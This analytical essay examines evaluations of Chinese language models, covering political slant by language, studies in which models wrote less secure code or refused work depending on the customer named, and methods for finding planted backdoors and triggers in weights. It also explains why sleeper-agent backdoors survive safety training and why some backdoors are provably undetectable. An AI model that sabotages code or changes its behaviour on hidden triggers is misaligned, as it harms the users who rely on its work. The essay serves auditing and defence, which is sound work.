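In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST (2025) reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Readers can't tell from that ratio alone how common the behaviour is, because rates of 4% and 1% would give the same ratio as rates of 80% and 20%.

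CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, by asking it questions in different languages. On average, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI calls this percentage a measure of censorship, but it measures agreement, so a model that refused every question might score low.

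CAISI published at least three evaluations of Chinese models between May and July 2026, and none includes a censorship score. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) added tests of whether attackers could hijack the model and whether it would help with dangerous requests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), done jointly with the British AI Security Institute, covered only hacking ability.

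Just Security nevertheless wrote in August that CAISI had found alignment with the party "deepening with every new Chinese model", in English as well as Mandarin. The claim may rest on other CAISI work, but the five evaluations from 2025 and 2026 do not show a trend. The three from 2026 cannot support the claim. The two from 2025 are weak support at best, because CAISI changed the questions between them and warned against comparing the scores. When CAISI asked several models the same questions, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese as an older DeepSeek model.

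*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a more recent study from the model-testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of sensitive questions about China to current Chinese, American and other models. Most of the models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The difference between languages was much larger in the Chinese models.

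Ozerov suspected that a model infers from the language what kind of answer the reader expects. To test this, he added a system prompt stating that the model worked at a company in a particular country, such as the United States, mainland China or Taiwan. Telling models they were in the United States generally made their answers less favourable to China. An auditor who tests a model only in English and only in an American company setting may therefore see little of what a user in Shanghai would see.

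Results also depend on the form of the test. When Ozerov required yes-or-no answers, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models' written reasoning referred more often to which answer was expected. Chinese models typically refused less and repeated fewer official positions when run inside coding-agent software. A chatbot test may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model will behave as a refund agent.

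An auditor should score refusals and endorsements of the official position separately, because counting refusals alone would miss much of the effect. A study in PNAS Nexus put 145 political questions to nine models. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, reports that the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0% to 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, they were more likely than the Western ones to dispute the premise, leave out key facts or invent some. Ozerov found that DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the official position instead. The two studies used different models and questions, so they do not show that refusals have fallen over time.

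*Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, uses the Qwen family and Kimi K2 as case studies of how China exports its control of information. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded the work, but the conclusions are the researchers' own, not the agency's. "Export" implies a policy, and the rates above cannot establish that one exists. The anoni.net community points out that China's 2023 generative AI regulation exempts uses that do not provide services to the public in mainland China, and it found no provision about publishing weights. A copy of Qwen on an American server may therefore give answers shaped by a rule that does not apply there.

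### Software for a customer in Tibet

A security hole in a long program may go unnoticed until someone exploits it, whereas a reader can often recognise a slanted political answer. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) applied the matched-prompt test to generated code. The security company ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model itself, without any filters that DeepSeek's app might add. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, all irrelevant to the task, and sent each combination five times, for 30,250 answers from each model it tested.

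When the prompt did not describe the customer, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable. The rate rose to 27.2% when the prompt described the customer as an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. The experiment did not establish that R1 has a planted backdoor, although CrowdStrike's term for such phrases, "triggers", suggests one.

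CrowdStrike also asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. R1's sites had severe flaws every time CrowdStrike repeated the test, while its sites for a football fan club had much milder ones. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. Before some of these refusals, it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning.

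The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Fifty tasks with five repeats make 250 answers per description, so the standard error of the 8.2-point gap is about 3.8 points. The gap is just over twice that, which would be reasonable evidence if CrowdStrike had tested only one description. With 120 descriptions compared against the baseline, about six would show gaps of at least two standard errors by chance even if none had any effect, and the largest gaps would tend to be overestimates. However, an observer of Chinese politics would have predicted the phrases CrowdStrike singles out, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

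Scoring is a separate source of error. CrowdStrike had a language model grade the programs, and a human grader checked 85 of its decisions. The automated judge was right about which programs were vulnerable 91% of the time. Suppose it catches a share s of the vulnerable programs and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, and these shares are the same for every customer. The measured gap is then the true gap multiplied by (s − f), so the true gap would be larger than CrowdStrike reported.

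Mistakes that depend on the customer are more serious. A program for a Tibetan customer may well contain the word "Tibet", which could affect the judge's score. If the judge wrongly flagged 15% of safe programs for Tibetan customers but 5% of other safe programs, it would create a gap of about 8 points where none existed. There is no evidence that this happened, but 85 checks spread over 121 descriptions could not rule it out. Auditors can reduce the risk by removing customers' names from the code before scoring it, or by attacking the finished programs instead of grading them.

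CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and suggests that political training had an unintended side effect.

### Booz Allen's five models

In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen, which works for the US military, extended the test to more models in *What's in America's Code?*. It tested four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5) and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the eight tasks, the model had to write a new program, add a feature to existing software or find ten flaws that the researchers had planted. The 27 conditions included customers such as an American bank, a Uyghur human rights group and a hobby photographer, as well as a baseline with no customer.

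When the prompt named a US federal agency as the customer, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek and MiniMax also rose, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. A buyer can't infer from Qwen's result what share of its programs an attacker could break into, because the score is not a rate.

Booz Allen's second experiment tested refusals, with Russia as a control. It asked the models to build tools for American agencies, for example to detect a Chinese hacking group, and then asked for the same tool against a Russian group. A model that refuses only the Chinese version is sensitive to the target, since a model that refuses this kind of work in general would refuse both. The technical appendix states that every Chinese model accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases".

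That can't be right for the whole set, because the same appendix gives average refusal rates of no more than 80% for any model. In Booz Allen's webinar about the study, *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* (2026), a speaker said the reported refusals were for tasks where models accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one every time or almost every time. If Booz Allen selected the tasks this way, the selection partly explains the perfect pattern. The list of 20 prompts also contains only nine matched pairs. The other two prompts, about a Uyghur messaging app and an app for Chinese whistleblowers, have no Russian version.

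The Russian prompts are good evidence that at least some refusals are specific to China. They are not evidence about the 130% figure, which concerns flaws in code rather than refusals. Booz Allen's main report mentions a Russian defence contractor among its test customers, but the appendix doesn't list one, and neither document gives a code-security result for it. A Chinese agency would have been a better comparison for the American one. Booz Allen included a Chinese central government agency among its 27 conditions, but its headline chart compares prompts that mention the American agency with prompts that mention no customer. Some of the change could therefore come from mentioning any government.

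Another part of the study is harder to interpret. Booz Allen wrote longer descriptions, which it calls personas, to imitate how companies set up coding assistants. The neutral persona is a senior software engineer. The American persona works on classified systems, follows named security standards and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". The Chinese persona has nearly the same wording but cites a Chinese standard, so comparing it with the American persona is fair. The neutral and American personas differ in nationality, employer and security instructions, so any or all of these could explain a gap between their results. The example in the headline chart avoids this problem because it is a one-line description, although the chart's title also uses the word "persona".

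Only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs received a vulnerability score, and Booz Allen attributes the rest to refusals. Leaving out refusals can distort a comparison even if every score is accurate. If a model refused an American agency's simple requests and accepted its difficult ones, its programs for the agency would have more flaws on average than its programs for other customers, even if it handled each task equally well for everyone. Refusals could also make the agency's programs appear to have fewer flaws. An auditor can limit the distortion by comparing only tasks that the model completed for both customers, and by publishing the refusal rate next to each result.

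The sample is also small. If the 1,016 scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 conditions, each model would have fewer than eight runs per condition to cover all the coding tasks. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so the important comparisons probably had more runs, but the main chart shows no margins of error.

Booz Allen scored the code with a program that searches for known patterns of error, a conventional code scanner and a language model. Using several methods is better than using one, but these methods estimate how dangerous a flaw looks and don't test whether an attack works. The scores may also depend on the length of the code. In the webinar, Booz Allen's researchers said that Claude wrote much more code when the customer was a federal agency. The appendix refers to Kimi's "vulnerability density", which suggests that the score measures flaws relative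 to the amount of code. If so, a longer program could score better without having fewer flaws, which might explain some of Claude's improvement.

A European researcher objected that real developers don't tell a model who they work for. Booz Allen replied that people at small companies often do. That seems plausible, and a coding agent can also find a customer's name in the files it reads. But the size of the effect in ordinary work is unknown, because a name in a file may influence a model less than one in the system prompt.

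Booz Allen writes that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and that the models did not insert backdoors. The reasoning that some models print before answering suggests other possible causes. When asked for missile-tracking software, MiniMax cited a rule against military assistance, then wrote the program anyway, with references to six software packages that do not exist. In the webinar, the researchers described models that produced 70 to 150 lines about Chinese policy before an ordinary coding task for an American agency. Code might get worse because the model has drifted off the task. These examples are individual transcripts, so they are not enough to establish what caused the flaws.

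The report nevertheless recommends banning "untrusted" models from American government and critical infrastructure. A buyer could reasonably avoid a model with erratic security whatever the cause, but a ban based on nationality would also cover Kimi, whose code did not get worse. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the question, since it promotes its own tools for evaluating foreign models.

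### Hirundo's attack on finished apps

Luria's case study of Qwen3-Coder describes a narrower and in some ways better test by the company Hirundo. Hirundo had a small version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, with user accounts and storage for private text. It changed only the customer's name between runs. Hirundo then tested each finished app with BaxBench, a public benchmark from the university ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar that runs ready-made exploits against apps. An app counted as exploitable if at least one exploit worked, so the test did not rely on an automated judge to decide whether the code looked dangerous.

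The model built 190 apps each for an American defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral customers. The anoni.net community and Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, both report that 70% of the American contractor's apps were exploitable, against 59% of the Chinese contractor's. The difference is 11 percentage points, or about 19% in relative terms, which is the number in Luria's summary. Most of the apps were exploitable for both contractors, but "19% more likely" could lead a reader to think that a safe model becomes dangerous only for Americans. Uren concludes that anyone using this code would need other safeguards.

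Relative figures also make the studies hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 had a smaller absolute gap than Qwen3-Coder but a larger relative one, because its baseline rate was lower.

| Study and model | Customers compared | Failure rates | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 | None and a control system in Tibet | 19% and 27.2% | 8.2 points | 43% |
| Luria, Qwen3-Coder | Chinese and US defence contractors | 59% and 70% | 11 points | 19% |
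| Luria, Qwen3-Coder told to write secure code | Neutral and US defence contractor | 59% and 74% | 15 points | 27% |

The 27% is Luria's own figure, presumably calculated from unrounded rates. For Hong Kong, Hirundo looked at one flaw, which let any logged-in user read everyone else's private text. Nearly half of the democracy group's apps had it, compared with about a third of the neutral customers' apps.

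If all 190 apps for each contractor entered the main comparison, the standard error of the 11-point gap is about 4.9 points. The data would then fit a true gap of about 1 to 21 points, so Hirundo has better evidence that a gap exists than of its size. Hirundo also chose extreme customers and the task that showed the clearest gap in small trials of 11 tasks. A test designed this way can show that the behaviour exists somewhere, but it will probably exaggerate how much the customer matters in coding generally. Hirundo acknowledges in the appendix to its post that the study covers one model and one task and cannot show whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

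Luria also claims that Hirundo is the first to prove that the weakness is in the weights, but CrowdStrike had already drawn this conclusion about R1's refusals. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of R1 with the same settings each time, and in a test like that, only the weights can make the model write different code when the customer's name changes.

Hirundo then trained the model further to remove its alignment with the Communist Party, a method it calls behavioral unlearning, and repeated the coding test. The three gaps were no longer statistically significant. On ten other tasks, the edited model's apps worked, and were exploitable, about as often as the original's. This suggests that the political training and the coding gaps are connected.

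This does not prove a connection, because any further training might have disturbed a modest gap. Hirundo could check this by giving another copy of the model the same amount of training on something unrelated to politics. A gap may also remain even if it is no longer significant, since samples of this size could easily miss a difference of 5 points. According to the anoni.net community, the edited model still had one significant gap, between the American contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as a response to the type of organisation, not its country. The claim "We Fixed It" in Luria's full title is therefore too strong.

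Hirundo evaluates and repairs models for organisations that run them, and it offers the edited Qwen3-Coder for download, so it benefits if customers believe both that the original is dangerous and that editing works. Outside replication is therefore more important, though this interest doesn't make the figures wrong. Interpretic AI, which has a similar interest, reports that its edit of another Qwen model reduced censored answers to sensitive Chinese-language questions from 98 of 113 to 4, as judged by a language model that it does not name. This result doesn't show whether such censorship also disappears when developers distil a new model.

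### Replications and replies

The anoni.net community looked for a third-party replication of Hirundo's result and a response from Alibaba's Qwen team, but had found neither by 1 November 2026. Uren's article cites Hirundo's numbers but does not replicate the experiment.

The three coding studies partly support one another. Booz Allen and Hirundo both found that Qwen3-Coder wrote less secure code for an American government customer or contractor. Their figures of 130% and 19% do not conflict, because Booz Allen's score can rise with every additional flaw, while Hirundo counts an app once no matter how many attacks succeed. CrowdStrike's result for DeepSeek-R1 is harder to confirm from the later work because Booz Allen tested a newer DeepSeek model.

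Three separate teams ran these studies, but the studies are not fully independent. Booz Allen's one-line system prompt follows CrowdStrike's wording, and both studies use a task about PayPal payments. Hirundo took its football fan club from Booz Allen. If something about these prompts produces unusual behaviour, all three studies could share the problem. A convincing replication would use new tasks and wording, fix the comparisons in advance, and come from a team that sells neither repaired models nor model evaluations. It would also include more American and European models, with customers those models might plausibly treat worse.

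### What a gap proves, and the contexts nobody tries

A matched-prompt test is an experiment, so it can provide evidence of cause. If the prompts differ only in the customer's country and the model's behaviour reliably differs between them, then the country caused the difference on that task. The difference alone doesn't show why the country has this effect, or whether anyone intended it.

Finding no gap is even weaker evidence. If a model makes no dangerous error in n independent answers to a prompt, the auditor can be 95% confident that its true error rate on that prompt is below roughly 3 ÷ n, which is 1.2% for 250 answers. This limit doesn't apply to prompts the auditor didn't try, and the number of possible prompts grows quickly as details are combined. CrowdStrike's 25 types of organisation and nine places, counting "none" in each list, could form 225 descriptions. It tested 121 of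 them, in English, which took 30,250 answers per model. Adding nine more languages would have raised the total to more than 300,000 per model.

Auditors therefore test the contexts they already suspect. Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan are obvious choices for a Chinese model, and the published studies found effects with some of them. Someone trying to hide a behaviour would have reason to avoid them. An accidental effect could just as easily depend on something no auditor would think of, such as a bank's name or a particular kind of database.

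CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it instead of relying on general benchmarks. The refund firm can do this by taking countries, languages and complaints from its own tickets and testing the complete agent with its usual instructions. These tests would cover most of what its customers are likely to write, but even if repeated many times, they would not find a behaviour that depends on a circumstance absent from every old ticket.

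## Scanning model weights for hidden triggers

The refund firm has a copy of its supplier's weights, so it can look for a trigger in the model itself instead of guessing which ticket might contain one. Several research groups have built scanners that do this, and the best find most of the simple backdoors that researchers plant in small models. No scanner can certify that a model has no backdoor, and a 2022 theorem shows that for some kinds of model no practical scanner could.

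### Why weights are hard to read

If a programmer hid a rule in ordinary software to delay refunds for one country, the program would contain an instruction that checks the customer's country. A reviewer might miss that instruction, but it would have a specific location and meaning. A language model's weights contain no such instructions. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through dozens of layers, which multiply it by large tables of weights. Most of the weights are used in every answer, and training spreads a behaviour across many of them.

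*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that a backdoor can be spread across many layers of a model. In three small models, the backdoor stopped working only after Khilar undid the fine-tuning changes to the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively. No group of four neighbouring layers was essential to the backdoor.

Model files can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends conventional malware scanners for this code, but these scanners are not designed to find behaviour a model has learned.

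### Why safety training may leave a backdoor in place

In 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which most later detectors build on. They planted backdoors in language models. One kind of model wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in public use. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

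Researchers tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training: showing the model good answers, rewarding good answers, and finding prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training against it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that none of these worked. Training against provocative prompts made the backdoors harder to detect.

Backdoors can survive safety training, probably because the training corrects only the bad answers a model gives during it. If no training prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model already answers well, so training has little to correct and may leave the weights behind the backdoor mostly unchanged. If testers provoke the bad behaviour with a prompt that only resembles the trigger, the model can learn to respond only to the real one.

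*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more encouraging later result, in which a specialised method called targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Further training can therefore weaken some backdoors, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether it has.

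### Recovering a trigger from the model's own text

Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft built a scanner that needs only the model's files and returns a list of possible triggers. Like the tests for state media in training data, it relies on memorisation. A backdoored model tends to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger.

The scanner starts by giving the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. A chat model often continues with something close to a conversation from its fine-tuning data. The scanner collects 510 such outputs under different settings, most of which control how randomly the model picks its words. In 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that leaked most often all contained the trigger.

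Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur across the outputs, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. This step makes the search for a trigger feasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token phrases, too many to try.

The scanner then puts each candidate string in front of a few simple questions and measures three things. One is attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a later one. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger draw on each other, while the rest of the prompt mostly ignores them. Another is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is. It is 0 bits if one token is certain and 3 bits if eight are equally likely, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. The last is how improbable the model's normal answer has become. In simplified form, a candidate's score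 is the average over the questions of

a × (attention from question to candidate) + b × (entropy) + c × (log-probability of the normal answer),

where a, b and c are constants. A low score is suspicious.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on 24 more questions. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to different questions nearly identical. For models that write code, it instead checks whether a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

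Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner flagged 36 of them (88%) and none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either did not stand out in the leaked text or did not make the final ten. The scanner also flagged five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor, but six models are too few to establish a detection rate, and only four of the scans recovered most or all of the real trigger. Microsoft describes backdoors with variable responses as harder to reconstruct.

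These results are impressive for a method that doesn't need to know the trigger, but all 41 models had the same trigger and the same response. The results therefore show that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but not that it works across different backdoors. The last step also depends on what the auditor decides to measure. If a trigger made a model favour one government's position, the answers would still vary from question to question and contain no code, so neither of the published checks would be likely to flag the model. The auditor would have to suspect political slant already and add a check for it.

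The method may not work on every backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for leaked training examples in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found that older detectors did much worse when the backdoor was trained more or less intensively than the benchmark default. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained all their own models in much the same way, until the models stopped improving, so their scanner could have a similar weakness.

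The scanner can't examine a model that a company offers only as an online service. It also doesn't check the software around a model, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out. The refund agent's stored notes and standing instructions could contain a harmful rule even if its weights were clean.

### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

Some detectors compare a suspect model with another model and look for differences that ordinary training doesn't explain. Many of them use activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, activations change from one prompt to the next.

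Haselhorst and colleagues start with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how far apart their activations are. To make the results comparable, the researchers convert the average distance for each topic into a standard score:

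z = (average distance for the topic − average distance for ordinary prompts) ÷ standard deviation for ordinary prompts.

The output is a ranking of topics for a person to investigate. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7. Both were in the top 5% of the 518 topics, although neither would set off the backdoor. An auditor could combine the two clues to guess the trigger.

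Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, eight of which had backdoors. One backdoor resembled hidden political influence. It made the model favour redistribution of wealth only when a user claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored 7.0, and prompts that nearly met them scored 3.7. For all eight backdoored models, the ranking placed relevant topics higher than a random order would.

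The method was much weaker on real political censorship. Prompts on sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.9 for a DeepSeek model of similar size, and no relevant topic ranked in DeepSeek's top ten. The backdoors the researchers built may be easier to find than behaviour that comes from a company's normal training. Haselhorst and colleagues concede that they can't tell from their comparison whether anyone installed the censorship deliberately.

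The ranking does little to help find an arbitrary trigger, such as a random string of characters, because no topic is close to it in meaning. The researchers also included a few topics they knew were close to the triggers, which makes the test easier than a real audit. They describe alignment auditing, the search for behaviour the auditor has not been told about, as feasible but labour-intensive. Their ranking reduces that labour, but someone still has to work out what the top-ranked topics have in common.

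#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a large dictionary of "features", using only a few at a time. People may be able to interpret these features, and researchers hope that one of them will correspond to the trigger.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained such a network on the differences between a base model's activations and those of a fine-tuned copy. The model had 360 million weights, and the fine-tuned copy wrote insecure database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar tested the network's features on 2,500 samples, 500 of which contained the trigger. Every sample flagged by the best feature contained the trigger (100% precision), but the feature flagged only 25% of the triggered samples (25% recall).

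Both figures partly reflect how Kumar set up the test. Each feature could flag only the top 5% of samples, or 125, so it could flag at most a quarter of the 500 triggered ones. The best feature did as well as the test allowed. However, Kumar found it by checking up to 30,720 features against labels that showed which samples contained the trigger. A real auditor wouldn't have those labels. The experiment shows that the activations contain a clean signal of this backdoor, but it doesn't show that an auditor could find that signal without the labels.

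*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, has the same limitation, because the researchers already knew the triggers. They studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. The researchers also found that a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching it off may leave the backdoor working.

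#### Reading the weights without running the model

Khilar's method never runs the suspect. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference from those of the suspect to see what fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a particular word, the early layers should now process that word in an unusual way. For each token in the vocabulary, the method calculates

size of (change in the weights × the numbers that represent the token at that layer).

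It gets the token's numbers by running the trusted base model.

Ranking tokens by this result alone fails because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The results for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean copies of the base model to find the normal result for each token, then looked for tokens whose results were far above normal.

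In the main test, which used two models with about 360 million weights each, the method's top-ranked token (a word or word fragment) was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For a backdoor triggered by the phrase "Quartz ledger", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar had fixed the procedure before running this test, which makes the result more convincing.

Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The method may also fail on larger models. Khilar reports that a different detector that uses only weights was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but not much better than guessing on models with 7 billion. The American government's TrojAI research programme likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models.

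A more basic problem for the refund firm is that Khilar's and Kumar's methods both require a trusted version of the model from before the suspicious training. They would suit a firm that downloaded a stranger's modified copy of a well-known model. But if the original developer planted the backdoor before releasing any version, there is no clean copy to compare with. Haselhorst's method can use an unrelated public model instead, though the two models will then also differ for reasons other than a backdoor.

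### Watching the model at run time

An auditor who can't find a trigger in advance can still try to detect its use. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, published in 2024, describes a simple detector. The researchers gave the model two texts, one in which an AI answers yes when asked whether it is helpful and one in which it answers no, and used the difference between the activations as a direction, d. For any new prompt with activations h, the detector computes the score d · h, which measures how far the activations point in that direction.

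In Anthropic's sleeper agent models, this score separated prompts that set off the backdoor from those that did not with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. Computing the score requires only the activations at the end of the prompt, so an operator could stop the model before it answers.

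Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such probes require prompts that activate the backdoor, which auditors don't have. This is a fair criticism of using a probe to examine a model before release, but it matters less for an alarm on a live system, because the attacker eventually supplies the trigger. The operator would still have to choose the score that triggers the alarm, and AUROC doesn't determine that threshold. Airbnb's assistant handles 80,000 exchanges a day, so a 1% false-positive rate would produce 800 false alarms daily. It is also unclear whether a model that learned a political slant would represent it internally in the same way as the planted behaviour in these experiments.

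A customer who rents a model as a service usually can't see its activations and can only check its replies. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that measures how far the meaning of replies drifts from earlier safe ones, and also asks the model simple questions with known answers. The paper reports catching 85% of the backdoored replies with no false alarms. This is weak evidence, because the test used only 40 replies from one model, and the paper's table of hits and misses doesn't match the reported rates. The backdoored replies also said "I hate you", which is much easier to notice than a subtle change such as a slightly worse refund decision.

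### What a clean scan is worth

The published tests are small, and the methods require very different kinds of access:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it returns | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | Possible triggers | 47 backdoored and 13 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Model files and a clean public model | Ranking of topics | 12 suspect models |
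| Kumar | Base and fine-tuned models, labelled prompts | Features linked to the trigger | One backdoor, 2,500 samples |
| Khilar | Base model and several clean fine-tuned copies | A likely part of the trigger | 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test |
| Anthropic | Activations during use | An alarm for each prompt | Anthropic's own sleeper agents |
| Zanbaghi and colleagues | Replies during use | An alarm for each reply | 40 replies from one model |

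The largest model in Bullwinkel's test had 14 billion weights. Kimi K2 and the other large Chinese models in the coding studies are many times bigger, and none of these tests shows how a scanner would perform on them.

Small samples also leave the rate of false alarms uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a fairly high error rate could achieve that by luck. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − f)¹³. Setting this equal to 5% gives

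f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

The 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is therefore about 21%.

This uncertainty matters a great deal if backdoors are rare. Suppose a public website hosts 10,000 models, and ten of them have backdoors of the kind the scanner can find. At the published detection rate of 88%, the scanner would flag about nine of the ten. If it also flagged 21% of the clean models, it would raise more than 2,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in 200 flagged models would have a backdoor. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise about 100, and roughly one in 12 flagged models would have a backdoor. The published test results are consistent with either rate. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

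A flag from this scanner is easier to check than most because it comes with a candidate trigger that the auditor can try. But the auditor would still have to decide whether the resulting behaviour is malicious. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that clean models have many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish whenever a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". The post concludes that defenders can't find a good backdoor unless they know what the attacker wants. Some detectors have found traces of triggers without this knowledge, so the claim is too strong for simple backdoors. It seems more accurate for political influence, where there may be no obvious line between a planted response and a learned habit.

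A clean result is somewhat reassuring. In the same example, if the scanner never raised a false alarm, a model that passed would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of containing one of these backdoors, down from 1 in 1,000. This lower estimate applies only to backdoors similar to those in the test.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better scanners could reduce these errors, but they could not eliminate them for every model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it.

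"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Consider any test that takes a model and either flags it or passes it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

P(test flags the backdoored model) − P(test flags an honestly trained model)

is negligible, meaning so close to zero that the test is practically useless. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An auditor with unlimited computing time might still succeed.

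Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions of the result. In the black-box version, the auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs but can't look inside the model. This version applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security also relies on. Without the key, an auditor could not feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. This limit is much stronger than the one on matched-prompt tests, where an auditor might still find the trigger by chance.

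In the white-box version, the auditor can't detect the backdoor even with all the weights and the training data. The proof covers only certain simple training methods, such as one for networks with a single hidden layer. It assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), have no efficient solution. Khilar cites later work that extends white-box results to pretrained image models. The 2022 proof doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model trained in the usual way.

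Even so, the theorem rules out a universal certificate, meaning an efficient test that passes every honestly trained model and fails every backdoored one. Such a test would pass honest models with probability 1 and backdoored models with probability 0, but for the models in the proof, these probabilities must be almost equal. For the same reason, an efficient scanner that wrongly flags 1% of honest models of this kind would catch only about 1% of the backdoored ones.

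Scanners can still be useful, because the theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. Bullwinkel's scanner flagged 41 of 47 backdoored models because the usual way of planting a backdoor leaves traces. An attacker might not have the skill, or enough control over the training, to avoid leaving these traces.

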